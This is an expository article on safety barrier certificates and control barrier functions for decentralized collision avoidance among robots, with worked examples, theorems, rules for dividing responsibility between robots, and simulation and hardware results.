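# Safety barrier certificates for decentralized collision avoidance among many robots

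## Barrier functions and the safety filter

A safety barrier certificate is a set of constraints on the commands that a team of robots may carry out. If the robots start clear of one another and every command satisfies the constraints, they stay clear for as long as they run. Each constraint applies to one pair of robots that could collide. In the decentralized form, each robot computes its own commands from information about its neighbors, without a central computer.

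*Multi-Robot Coordination and Safe Learning Using Barrier Certificates* (Wang, 2018) notes that robot teams have uses in automated warehouses, farming, transport and environmental monitoring. Designers usually start from the task, such as holding a formation or covering an area, and then add a hand-made avoidance routine that takes over when two robots get close. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) points out that this works while the robots are sparse. In a crowded space, the avoidance routine runs most of the time, and the robots dodge each other instead of doing the task. Engineers had earlier worked out evasive maneuvers that kept an aircraft safe whatever a second aircraft did, but even with only two aircraft the computation could be too heavy for real-time use. "Velocity obstacle" methods, which pick a safe velocity directly,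 need little computation but assume that a robot can change its velocity instantly. Barrier certificates leave the task controller in charge and alter its commands only when they would break a constraint.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

A robot's state is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, here mostly its position and velocity. A team's state combines the states of all its robots. Control engineers describe the set of safe states with a single function h of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For two robots whose centers must stay at least a distance Ds apart, h can be distance² − Ds².

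In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) define safety as the forward invariance of a set, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. This notion of safety goes back to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs. It covers only the absence of bad events, so a team of robots that never moves is safe. Computer scientists use the term liveness for the separate property that something good eventually happens.

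Checking forward invariance directly would mean following every trajectory the system could take. Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that checking the edge of the safe set is enough. For a system with no commands left to choose, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0. A state on the edge may move along it or turn back inside, but h may not be falling there. The theorem needs h to have a nonzero slope on the edge. For example, suppose a point moves along a line in the positive direction at constant speed 1, and the safe set x ≤ 0 is written as h = −x³. At x = 0, dh/dt is zero, so the condition holds, but the point still leaves the safe set. With h = −x, dh/dt is −1, so the condition correctly fails.

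Nagumo's condition is awkward for a controller, because it imposes nothing until the state has reached the edge and then demands an immediate correction. The obvious repair is to require dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, and for a time researchers did so. But this is far too strict: two robots ten meters apart could never come closer than ten meters. The barrier condition used today lies between the two:

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

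Here κ (kappa) is a continuous, strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so it may decrease quickly. The maximum allowed rate of decrease shrinks as the state approaches the boundary and is zero on the boundary, which is Nagumo's condition again.

The simplest choice is κ(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. If h falls as fast as the condition permits, then dh/dt = −γh, and the solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). This curve approaches zero but never reaches it, so the system can approach the edge without crossing it. Any other motion that satisfies the condition keeps h on or above this curve. A larger γ lets the system approach the edge faster, while a smaller one makes it slow its approach earlier.

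A control barrier function is a function h for which, at every state in the safe set, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such commands makes the safe set forward invariant. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse in their 2019 overview. If the safe set is closed and bounded, with a well-behaved boundary, and some control law keeps the system inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some κ. So the condition doesn't exclude any such set that a controller could keep the system inside. But the κ a designer chooses does rule out some harmless commands.

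Finding h is the hard part. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that no universal formula exists, and they give the example of a car on a race track. A fast car close to the boundary may be on the track now but unable to stay there, so being on the track is not enough to make a state safe. The set of states from which the car can stay on the track shrinks inward as its speed rises. For the same reason, a barrier for robots with inertia must depend on their speeds as well as the distance between them.

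### Two robots approaching each other

Robots commanded by velocity, called single integrators, avoid that complication because they can stop at once. Their barrier functions need only the distance between robots. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) uses this model for a laboratory of small wheeled robots that outside researchers operate over the internet.

Let the robots be at positions x₁ and x₂ with velocities u₁ and u₂, and let d be the distance between them. Then h = d² − Ds², and its rate of change is

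dh/dt = 2(x₁ − x₂)·(u₁ − u₂)

The dot product picks out the part of the relative velocity that lies along the line between the robots, so the right-hand side equals 2d times the rate at which the distance grows. Write c for the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks. The barrier condition with κ(h) = h becomes −2dc ≥ −(d² − Ds²), or

c ≤ (d² − Ds²) / 2d

With d = 1.0 m and Ds = 0.5 m, the limit is (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375 m/s. It falls to zero as the robots approach the minimum distance:

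| Distance (m) | h (m²) | Highest closing speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.75 | 0.938 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.244 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.092 |
| 0.51 | 0.0101 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two robots start 1.0 m apart and always approach each other as fast as the barrier condition allows. They are 0.73 m apart after one second, 0.59 m after two, and 0.505 m after five. After ten seconds the distance is about 0.03 mm above the 0.5 m minimum, and it never reaches that minimum.

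The condition restricts only the closing speed. Two robots exactly 0.5 m apart may circle each other at any speed, since that leaves the distance unchanged. The 0.375 m/s limit applies to the pair and does not determine which robot slows down, so one robot could approach at the full 0.375 m/s while the other stands still.

### The safety filter

The controller that pursues the task without regard to collisions is the nominal controller. The safety filter is a program that stands between it and the motors. Many times a second it takes the nominal command û, which may be unsafe, and replaces it with the command u that solves

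minimize ‖u − û‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

For many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. At a known state, dh/dt is then linear in u plus a constant, so the constraint is linear in u too. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), and ordinary computers can solve a small QP in milliseconds. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt call the resulting filter "minimally invasive" because it changes the nominal command only when that command violates the constraint, and then substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

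A single constraint divides the space of commands in two, and the filter moves a forbidden command perpendicularly onto the boundary. If the two robots are again 1.0 m apart, each with a nominal velocity of 0.3 m/s straight at the other, they would close at 0.6 m/s, which is 0.225 m/s too fast. A filter that controls both robots takes half of the excess from each, so they advance at 0.1875 m/s. If one of them also had a sideways velocity, the filter would leave it unchanged. If one robot instead drives at 0.5 m/s toward another whose nominal command is to stand still, the excess is 0.125 m/s. The filter again splits it evenly, because that minimizes the total change to the commands, so the first robot slows to 0.4375 m/s and the second backs away at 0.0625 m/s.

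A filter can also leave the nominal command alone until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to a fallback controller. In principle this interferes least, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues warn that the switching can make a robot jerk back and forth when its task keeps driving it toward the edge. The QP starts correcting earlier and does so more smoothly.

The filter's weakness is that it minimizes the change to the commands only at the present moment, which may not minimize the change over a whole journey. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes such commands as only "pointwise" optimal, or myopic. In the head-on example, the robots slow down and avoid a collision, but if their nominal commands never change, they end up stuck facing each other a little over half a meter apart.

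The filter also needs at least one command that satisfies all the constraints. Velocity-controlled robots always have one, because every pair's constraint holds if all the robots stop. For other machines, safety and actuator constraints can conflict, leaving no such command and making the QP infeasible, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

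### From proofs about fixed systems to commands for swarms

The word "barrier" has three related meanings in this literature. The oldest comes from optimization, where a barrier function is a penalty, such as −log h, that a solver adds to the objective it is minimizing. The penalty grows without bound as a candidate solution approaches the edge of the allowed region, which keeps the solver inside it. The problem need not involve motion, and the penalty alone does not guarantee how a machine will behave over time.

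Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, took up the word for a kind of proof. Their subject was hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as when digital software controls a physical plant. The system is fixed, its controller included, and the question is whether it can ever get from a given set of starting states to a given unsafe region. A barrier certificate is a function B that settles the matter if it meets three conditions:

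- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B = 0, the motion of the system does not increase B, whatever the disturbances.

A trajectory then starts on the low side of B = 0 and cannot cross it. With B = −h, the third condition is Nagumo's. The method does not require computing the set of states the system can reach, as nearly all earlier methods did. Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a stricter version in which B may not increase anywhere. It certifies fewer systems, but the functions that satisfy it form a convex set, so standard optimization software can search for a polynomial certificate when the system's equations are also polynomials. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* later extended the method to random systems, where it gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the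 unsafe set.

A certificate of this kind comes from analyzing a system before it runs, with its commands already determined, whereas a control barrier function is used during operation to choose the commands. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer proposed the first functions of that name in 2007. According to the 2019 overview, their condition in effect still required some command with dh/dt ≥ 0, the requirement that would forbid distant robots to approach each other.

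Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, relaxed the earlier condition. They kept the kind of barrier used in optimization, a function B that goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set, but let it grow at a rate of up to γ/B. Substituting B = 1/h gives dh/dt ≥ −γh³, which is the barrier condition with a cubic κ. In their example, a car follows another and must keep a gap in meters of at least half its speed in kilometers per hour, so 50 m at 100 km/h. The controller treats the gap as a hard constraint in a QP and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one, which the QP may violate with a penalty. The car therefore departs from the chosen speed when the two conflict.

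Researchers have since come to prefer functions that go to zero at the edge of the safe set over functions that go to infinity there, mainly because real machines do not match their models. As Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) put it in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, there are "two sides of zero" but only one side of infinity. If a modeling error lets the two robots in the example drift to 0.45 m apart, 1/h no longer has a meaningful value, but h is still well defined, at −0.0475. The barrier condition, with κ extended to negative values, then requires the robots to separate at 0.053 m/s or more, which drives them back toward the safe set.

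A year after the cruise-control paper, *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015) extended barrier constraints from one machine to a swarm of robots commanded by acceleration, and tested them in simulation and on several real robots. In this paper, as in the name of the method, a "certificate" is the collection of constraints, one for each pair of robots, that commands must satisfy while the robots run. The term had previously meant a function that proves something about a finished system.

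Borrmann and colleagues gave the method in a centralized and a decentralized form. In the centralized form, one computer has the states and nominal commands of all the robots and solves a single QP for the entire team. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of robots, but the number of pairs grows with its square, so 10 robots make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. In the decentralized form, each robot solves a QP for its own command, with constraints only for the robots near it. Pickem and colleagues calculated that, with a minimum distance of 8 cm and a neighborhood of 20 cm, at most 26 other robots fit around any one of theirs. Each QP therefore has two unknowns and at most 26 pairwise constraints, however large the team.

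The researchers also timed both forms. For 10 robots, the centralized computation took 5.6 milliseconds per cycle and the decentralized one took 3.2 milliseconds per robot. For 100 robots, the times were 78.0 and 5.4 milliseconds. The decentralized times are somewhat idealized because a single desktop computer did the work for all the robots and the researchers divided its total time by the number of robots, which leaves out any delay in sensing or communication. The decentralized form also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for dividing each pair's constraint between the two robots, because the constraint contains both velocities and each robot controls only its own.

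## How local constraints protect a whole team

In their 2017 paper on multirobot systems, Wang and colleagues construct certificates for robots with inertia. They model each robot as a double integrator, so its command is an acceleration. Robot i has an acceleration limit αi and a speed limit βi. They start with a barrier for two robots and divide the resulting constraint so that each robot can enforce its own part. They then show that a robot can ignore teammates beyond a certain distance.

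### A barrier based on braking distance

As before, d is the distance between two robots and c is their closing speed. If both robots accelerate away from each other as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at the rate αi + αj. It reaches zero after c/(αi + αj) seconds, and in that time the distance shrinks by c²/(2(αi + αj)). The robots therefore keep the minimum distance Ds if

c² / (2(αi + αj)) ≤ d − Ds

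Solving for c gives the highest closing speed from which they can still stop approaching in time. The barrier function is the margin between that speed and the actual one:

h = √(2(αi + αj)(d − Ds)) + ḋ

Here ḋ is the rate of change of the distance, which equals −c. If both acceleration limits are 1 m/s² and the robots have 1 m to spare (d − Ds = 1 m), the square root is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2, so they may close at up to 2 m/s. With 0.25 m to spare the limit is 1 m/s, and with 1 cm to spare it is 0.2 m/s. Two robots with 1 m to spare and a closing speed of 2.5 m/s have not collided, but they are outside the safe set because even full braking would not keep them Ds apart.

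This barrier, too, restricts only the closing speed. Two robots driving in convoy at full speed have a closing speed of zero, so the barrier allows them to be barely more than Ds apart. The robot in front can then hardly brake, because slowing down would close the gap. The paper also gives a stricter version that always leaves every robot room to stop completely.

### Two local constraints from one

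The barrier condition, with κ(h) = γh³, is dh/dt ≥ −γh³. The rate dh/dt contains the second derivative of the distance, and this is where the robots' accelerations enter. Let ai be robot i's acceleration toward robot j, and aj robot j's acceleration toward robot i, with negative values for braking. Let w be the sideways part of their relative velocity, and s the square root in the formula for h, which is the highest safe closing speed. The condition then becomes

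ai + aj ≤ b, where b = γh³ + w²/d − (αi + αj)c/s

The value of b depends only on the current positions and velocities and on fixed constants. Its first term is the slack that the barrier condition allows. The second accounts for how robots passing each other sideways will drift apart if they keep going straight. The third is the braking that the current closing speed requires. The left side is linear in the two commands because each acceleration is the part of a robot's command that points along the line between the two robots.

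A sum of two terms is easy to divide. Wang and colleagues give each robot a share of b in proportion to its acceleration limit:

ai ≤ b · αi/(αi + αj)

aj ≤ b · αj/(αi + αj)

Adding the two inequalities restores the original one. Any two shares that add up to one would do the same, and researchers have proposed several other ways to set them.

For the same two robots with 1 m to spare, γ = 1 and no sideways motion, a closing speed of 1 m/s gives b = 1 − 1 = 0, so neither robot may speed up toward the other. At 1.5 m/s, b is 0.125 − 1.5 = −1.375, and each robot must brake at 0.69 m/s² or more. At 2 m/s, b is −2, and both must brake at their full 1 m/s².

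Inside the safe set, c is never greater than s, so the third term of b is at most αi + αj, and the other two terms are never negative. With proportional shares, a single neighbor therefore never requires a robot to brake harder than it can. Several neighbors at once can still impose incompatible constraints, for instance when one is close in front and another close behind.

The division also works for other shapes and barriers. In *GJK-CBF*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between the closest points of two convex bodies, which may rotate as well as move. The rate of change of that distance is again a sum of one term for each robot's command, and each robot computes its own command.

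The local constraints are stricter than the joint one. Suppose that, at a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, one robot is about to brake at 1 m/s² for an unrelated reason. A central computer with this information would require only 0.375 m/s² of braking from the other robot. With local constraints, the other robot must still brake at 0.69 m/s², because it has to meet its own share without information about what its neighbor will do. The pair then brakes harder than safety requires. Wang and colleagues point out that decentralized filters therefore have to intervene earlier than a centralized one.

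### How far a robot must look

Beyond a certain distance, the barrier condition holds whatever the two robots do. The worst case is that both drive straight at each other at top speed while accelerating as hard as they can. Write A for the sum of their acceleration limits and B for the sum of their speed limits. As long as s is greater than B, the third term of b is smaller than A in magnitude, and the robots' own accelerations add at most another A. So h can't fall faster than 2A, and the condition holds if γh³ is at least 2A. Since h is at least s − B, it is enough that s ≥ B + ∛(2A/γ). Solving for the distance gives the neighborhood radius:

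D = Ds + (B + ∛(2A/γ))² / (2A)

In a mixed team, a robot does not know which teammate it will meet. The paper's formula therefore uses the team's lowest acceleration limit for the A in the denominator, and the highest speed and acceleration limits everywhere else.

For two robots with limits of 1 m/s² and 1 m/s and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, both A and B are 2. With γ = 4 the cube root is 1, and the radius is 0.5 + 3²/4 = 2.75 m. With γ = 0.5 the cube root is 2, and the radius is 0.5 + 4²/4 = 4.5 m. Two robots driving toward each other at top speed together need 1 m to brake, so at 1.5 m apart they could still just keep the minimum distance. The radius is larger than 1.5 m because the filter starts to brake gradually. A designer can raise γ until the radius fits the range of the robots' sensors, but no γ brings it down to 1.5 m. Robots with a shorter range than that would have to drive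 more slowly.

The derivation assumes that the limits bound the lengths of the velocity and acceleration vectors. The paper's model bounds each coordinate separately, so a robot moving diagonally can exceed the nominal limit by a factor of up to √2. The radius for robots with per-coordinate limits should be calculated from the larger values.

Wang and colleagues calculate the maximum number of neighbors within the radius as (D/Ds)², rounded up, which is 31 for a radius of 2.75 m. This is too low because it reserves a disc of radius Ds for each robot, whereas robots whose centers are Ds apart need discs of only half that radius. In tight hexagonal packing, more than 100 robots fit within 2.75 m of a given robot, and about 300 fit within 4.5 m. In practice, a robot will rarely have that many neighbors.

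### The team theorem

If every pair of robots starts with h ≥ 0, and every robot's command always satisfies its local constraints for the neighbors within its radius, then every pair keeps h ≥ 0 and no two robots ever come closer than Ds.

The proof considers each pair of robots separately. When two robots are within each other's radius, their local constraints add up to the full barrier condition, so h cannot become negative. When the distance exceeds either robot's radius, the condition holds automatically. The team is safe if every pair is safe, and no robot needs information about the team's size or what distant robots are doing.

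The theorem rests on six premises:

- The team starts in the safe set, which restricts the robots' initial speeds as well as their distances.
- Every robot obeys its local constraints at every moment.
- Each robot knows the acceleration limits of its neighbors.
- Each robot knows the current positions and velocities of its neighbors exactly.
- The robots adjust their commands continuously.
- Each robot always has a command, within its actuator limits, that satisfies all its constraints at once.

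A robot's estimate of its neighbor's acceleration limit is dangerous only if it is too high. If a robot believes that its neighbor can brake at 1 m/s² but the true limit is 0.5 m/s², the barrier allows them to close at 2 m/s with 1 m to spare, although they can stop in time only from 1.73 m/s or less. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, proved for a slightly different division of the constraint that underestimates preserve safety. A robot can therefore start by assuming that each neighbor has the lowest acceleration limit in the team, and raise its estimate when it sees a neighbor accelerate harder. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt also proved that the robots need not agree on γ, because two robots with different values are as safe as a pair that uses a weighted average of them.

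The requirement that robots have exact, current states has been harder to drop. Chen and colleagues still assume that each robot has the current states of all the robots it must avoid, and that messages arrive without delay or loss. Designers who expect sensing errors have to add a margin for them.

A digital controller computes a command, holds it for a short interval and then computes the next. Two robots closing at 2 m/s come 10 cm closer during a 0.05-second interval, but the controller checks the barrier condition only at the start. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming continuous control by proving safety for a controller that works in discrete steps. Its guarantee applies at the controller's updates, so the motion between them still needs a separate margin.

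The last premise fails most visibly in crowds. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* for teams that mix five kinds of robot, including car-like ones that can't reverse. The theorem also assumes a safe start, full compliance and a solvable QP for every robot at all times. They simulated 30 such robots crossing an area of 11 by 11 m. With equal shares, a robot's QP had no solution in 3.48% of its control steps on average, and in 13.47% for the robots that could only drive forward. Adapting the shares to each robot's abilities lowered the average to 1.92%, but pairs of robots still violated the safety distance about five times per trial, by an average of 1.8 cm. That distance included a margin around the robots' bodies, so a violation did not necessarily mean contact.

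### A bargain between robots

The certificate relies on the second premise, that every robot obeys, because the barrier counts the braking of both robots in a pair. It therefore lets them approach each other faster than either could handle by braking alone. Suppose two robots that can each brake at up to 1 m/s² are 1 m beyond the minimum distance and closing at the permitted 2 m/s. If one fails and keeps its velocity while the other brakes as hard as it can, they reach the minimum distance after 0.59 seconds, still closing at 1.41 m/s. They may then collide, even though the braking robot did everything its constraints required.

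A robot can rely on its own brakes alone, without counting on its neighbor to brake too. Wang and colleagues use this form of the barrier for moving obstacles, replacing αi + αj with αi. With 1 m to spare, the closing speed could then be no more than 1.41 m/s. This limit assumes that the obstacle keeps a constant velocity. A robot has to allow for much worse behavior if it is to be protected from whatever its neighbors might do.

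In simulations with mixed teams, Kim and colleagues compared their shared-responsibility method with a controller that allows for the worst velocities a robot's neighbors could have. With 10 robots, 97.4% reached their goals under shared responsibility and 33.4% under the worst-case controller. With 30 robots, the figures were 89.6% and 1.0%, because most of the worst-case robots froze on the way. When every robot allows for the worst from all its neighbors, the team soon has no room left to move. The two methods also differ in other respects, so the worst-case assumption may not explain the whole gap.

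### Simulations and robot experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the centralized and decentralized certificates on 20 simulated robots spaced evenly around a circle. Each robot's nominal controller drove it straight to the opposite side, so without the certificates all 20 would have met in the middle. Both versions brought every robot across without a collision. In the centralized run, the robots had passed through the crowded center by the last published snapshot, at time step 1,000. The last snapshot of the decentralized run is from step 5,000, and the robots in that run moved much more slowly when others were near. This suggests a fivefold slowdown, but the estimate is rough because the snapshots don't give exact arrival times and the robots in the decentralized run had different controller gains from one another.

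The decentralized version made up for this in computing time. Wang's team measured the time per control cycle on a laptop, with both versions considering only pairs of robots within the neighborhood radius:

| Robots | Centralized (ms) | Decentralized (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 | 6.00 |
| 60 | 28.8 | 5.99 |
| 100 | 238.3 | 8.05 |

At 238.3 ms per cycle, the central computer can update the commands only about four times a second. Two robots closing at 2 m/s would come almost half a meter closer between updates. At 8.05 ms, a robot can update its command more than 100 times a second. For a team of 20, the central computation is fast enough, so a stronger reason to decentralize is to avoid depending on a single computer and its communication links.

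The physical experiments used Khepera III robots, which are wheeled machines about 13 cm across. In the first, eight robots swapped places in a confined space, again with nominal controllers that would have made them collide. They started straight toward their goals, and the filters began to change their commands as the robots neared the center. The swap was complete by 15 seconds. In the second experiment, five robots traveled in a leader-follower formation through an area with fixed obstacles. The formation deformed near the obstacles because the filters gave avoidance priority over keeping formation, but all five robots got through without a collision.

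Khepera robots can't move sideways, so they are not double integrators. An additional controller made them behave approximately like double integrators, and the experiments show that the method tolerated this mismatch. The experiments demonstrated particular maneuvers and don't provide a failure rate.

Robots can also get stuck, as in the earlier head-on example. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their paper on mixed teams, and researchers are still studying it. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) treats avoiding deadlock as a requirement separate from safety. It defines deadlock as a state in which every robot is stopped, every command is zero, and no robot has cleared the region where they could collide.

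### Quadrotors

*Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) extended the certificates to quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors. A quadrotor must tilt before it can move sideways, and the torques that tilt it affect its position only through the fourth derivative. The model therefore uses the fourth derivative of position as the command, and the barrier constraint involves h and its first four derivatives.

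The minimum distance also has to depend on direction, because the air that one quadrotor pushes down can make another one below it crash. For two quadrotors separated by Δx, Δy and Δz, the barrier function is

h = Δx⁴ + Δy⁴ + (Δz/k)⁴ − Ds⁴

The fourth powers make the safe region a box with rounded corners, and k stretches it vertically. The researchers found k by flying one quadrotor over another and noting the separation at which the lower one became unstable.

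This version is centralized, with one QP modifying the whole team's planned flight paths before the quadrotors follow them. The QP always has a solution if the commands are unlimited, but that solution may demand more than the motors can deliver. The method therefore slows down the planned path whenever a quadrotor falls behind it. In a simulation of two quadrotors passing each other, this lowered the maximum tilt from 70° to 25° and the maximum thrust from 2.8 to 1.2 times what hovering requires. The paper leaves open whether slowing down always brings the commands within the motors' limits.

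In the experiments, five palm-sized Crazyflie quadrotors flew under a motion-capture system that updated their positions 50 times a second. Four hovered in a square while the fifth had to fly diagonally through it. The straight path would have passed within 18 cm of each of the four, less than the safety distance of 25 cm, but with the certificates the fifth got through in 3.4 seconds without a collision. It also flew through the formation while the other four were circling.

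## Dividing the duty to avoid within a pair

The barrier condition for two robots commanded by acceleration, ai + aj ≤ b, limits the sum of their accelerations toward each other. Robot i's responsibility share is the bound bi that its own acceleration must satisfy, ai ≤ bi. Any division with bi + bj = b keeps the pair safe if both robots comply. Most rules for dividing b make each bound a fraction of it.

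Safety does not require a particular division, so designers choose one on other grounds. The division affects how far the two robots together depart from their nominal commands, which of them loses more time, and whether each can brake hard enough to do its part.

The meaning of a fraction depends on the sign of b. When b is negative, the pair must brake, and a robot with 70% of b does most of the braking. When b is positive, the robots may speed up toward each other, and a robot with 70% of b gets most of that freedom. For robots commanded by velocity, the bound is never negative inside the safe set, so a larger fraction always means more freedom. In the earlier example, two such robots 1.0 m apart could close at 0.375 m/s. If one robot gets 70% of that, it may approach at 0.26 m/s and the other at 0.11 m/s. A robot with a share of zero may not approach at all. Chen and colleagues divide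 the constraint in this way with a user-chosen parameter β. They say that β allocates "avoidance responsibility", but the robot with the larger part may approach faster.

If the robots disagree about the split, they jointly guarantee that ai + aj ≤ bi + bj, which is enough only if bi + bj is no greater than b. Suppose that b is −1.375 m/s² and each robot assumes that the other has 70% of the duty. Each then brakes at 0.41 m/s², and together they fall 0.55 m/s² short of the required braking. If each assumes instead that it has the 70% itself, they brake harder than necessary and stay safe. Disagreement matters less for velocity-controlled robots. If both claim 70% of the allowance, they may close 1.4 times as fast as intended, but the limit still shrinks to zero at the minimum distance. This has the same effect as a larger γ.

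A responsibility share doesn't measure who caused a conflict. In the earlier example of two robots with 1 m to spare and a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, each had to accelerate away from the other at 0.69 m/s². If one of them were parked and the other did all the moving, the parked robot would still have to back away at that rate, although it did nothing to create the danger. A share also doesn't determine legal or moral blame. A robot may fail to do its share because a brake broke, and a robot that does its share exactly may still be somewhere its operator had no right to send it. Traffic law assigns roles by other criteria, such as who arrived first.

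### Equal halves

The simplest rule gives each robot half of the duty. Borrmann and colleagues used this rule in their swarm certificates, and Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5 in their simulations. The designer fixes the split in advance, so the robots don't need to exchange any information about it.

*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, by van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, applies the same idea without barriers. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with a neighbor if the neighbor kept its present velocity. A robot can avoid a passive object by choosing any velocity outside this set. Suppose two robots that both follow this rule are on a collision course, and a sideways change of 0.4 m/s in their relative velocity would let them pass. Each robot makes the whole change, then finds that its old velocity, which leads straight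 to its goal, is safe again and returns to it. The robots therefore keep switching between the two velocities.

In the reciprocal version, each robot takes the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle, so it makes half the change, 0.2 m/s in the example. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that this avoids collisions if both robots pass on the same side. They also prove that the robots pick the same side if each chooses the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because the two smallest changes are equal and opposite. The old velocities remain forbidden after the change, so the robots don't switch back to them and oscillate. Each robot needs only its neighbor's position, velocity and shape, which it can sense.

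The two robots can still choose conflicting sides to pass on, for example if a third robot blocks the nearest velocity for one of them. The paper calls this a "reciprocal dance", as when two people in a corridor step the same way. Barrier constraints keep the robots apart whichever side each one picks, so the conflict can delay them but not make them collide.

Van den Berg and colleagues also allow unequal shares when some robots have a natural priority. One robot makes a fraction of the change and the other makes the rest. Both robots must then know the fraction, whereas under the equal rule they already know it is half.

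### Shares by acceleration limit

Splitting the duty to avoid equally can require more of a slow-reacting robot than it can do. In their paper on mixed teams, Wang and colleagues divide the duty in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits and give three ways to do this.

Strategy A divides only the slack γh³, so each robot must compensate for the effect of its own motion on h. Strategy B divides all of b, as in the certificates described earlier. Strategy C divides the slack and the required braking, but each robot must account for the sideways part of its own motion. In a head-on encounter, B and C give the same result.

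All three strategies preserve the joint constraint, but they can require very different commands. Suppose that each robot's acceleration limit is 1 m/s², the robots have 1 m to spare, and one drives at 2 m/s toward the other, which is parked. Under B or C, each must accelerate away from the other at 1 m/s². Under A, the parked robot may stay where it is, but the moving one must brake at 2 m/s², twice its limit. Strategy A is closer to the ordinary idea that whoever creates a danger should remove it, so it can fail where the others work.

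Under A and B, each robot must know its neighbor's acceleration limit, either by recognizing the neighbor's type or by receiving the limit in a message. The formula for C also contains the limit, but Wang and colleagues proved that underestimating it is safe under C, so a robot can estimate it from its own sensor data. The estimate approaches the largest acceleration observed so far, and it doesn't exceed the true limit as long as sensor noise doesn't push the measurements above the true acceleration.

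A robot that underestimates how hard its neighbor can brake does more than its share. In the example with a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, a robot that assumes its neighbor can manage only 0.5 m/s² brakes at 0.86 m/s² instead of 0.69 m/s². The two robots may disagree about the split because their estimates differ, but if both estimates are low, their shares add up to more than the required total.

The same paper uses γ to set priorities. In a simulation of two robots with conflicting goals, the robot with the larger γ drove straight on while the other went around it. When the same robot had a smaller γ, it gave way. Wang and colleagues compare this to the priority that traffic gives an ambulance.

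A simulation tested the proportional shares with small robots that could accelerate at 1.2 m/s² and a large one limited to 0.6 m/s². Each robot had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. The large robot slowed down but kept to its path, and the small ones did more of the avoiding. A physical test paired three Khepera robots, limited to 2.0 m/s², with a Magellan Pro, a heavier robot 41 cm across and limited to 0.5 m/s². In each mixed pair, the Khepera had 80% of the duty to avoid. The Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan pushed forward, and all four reached their goals.

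### Shares by directional capability

A single acceleration limit doesn't capture how a robot's abilities vary with direction. A car-like robot, for example, may brake well but be unable to move sideways. CA-HCBF, the capability-aware method of Kim and colleagues, therefore recomputes the shares of the avoidance duty at every step from what each robot can do in its current state.

The method first divides the duty according to each robot's ability to accelerate toward its nominal controller's target velocity, giving more to the robot that can recover its progress more easily. It then checks how hard each robot can accelerate away from the other and adjusts the split if necessary so that neither gets more than it can deliver. Suppose the initial split is even, but one robot can supply only 30% of the required separating acceleration and the other can supply 90%. The first robot's share can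 then be anywhere from 10% to 30%, so the method lowers it from 50% to 30%. If the two together cannot supply the required acceleration, no split will work, and the method assigns half to each.

To compute the same split, the robots need each other's current capabilities and nominal velocities. A robot can't sense its neighbor's nominal velocity, so in practice the neighbor would have to send it. One robot must also set its share to one minus the other's. The formula contains a small constant to prevent division by zero, so if both robots applied the formula independently, their shares would add up to slightly less than one.

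In the simulations described earlier, teams of 20 came between the teams of 10 and 30, with 94.7% of robots reaching their goals. The average number of safety-distance violations per trial rose from 0.1 with 10 robots to 1.2 with 20 and about five with 30. A comparison that varied only the rule for the shares shows which robots benefit. It measured how often a robot's QP had no solution:

| Rule for the shares | All robots, team of 20 | Forward-only robots, team of 20 | All robots, team of 30 | Forward-only robots, team of 30 |
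|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 1.68% | 7.17% | 3.48% | 13.47% |
| Capability, without the final check | 1.56% | 6.22% | 2.29% | 8.86% |
| Capability, with the final check | 0.84% | 3.04% | 1.92% | 6.62% |

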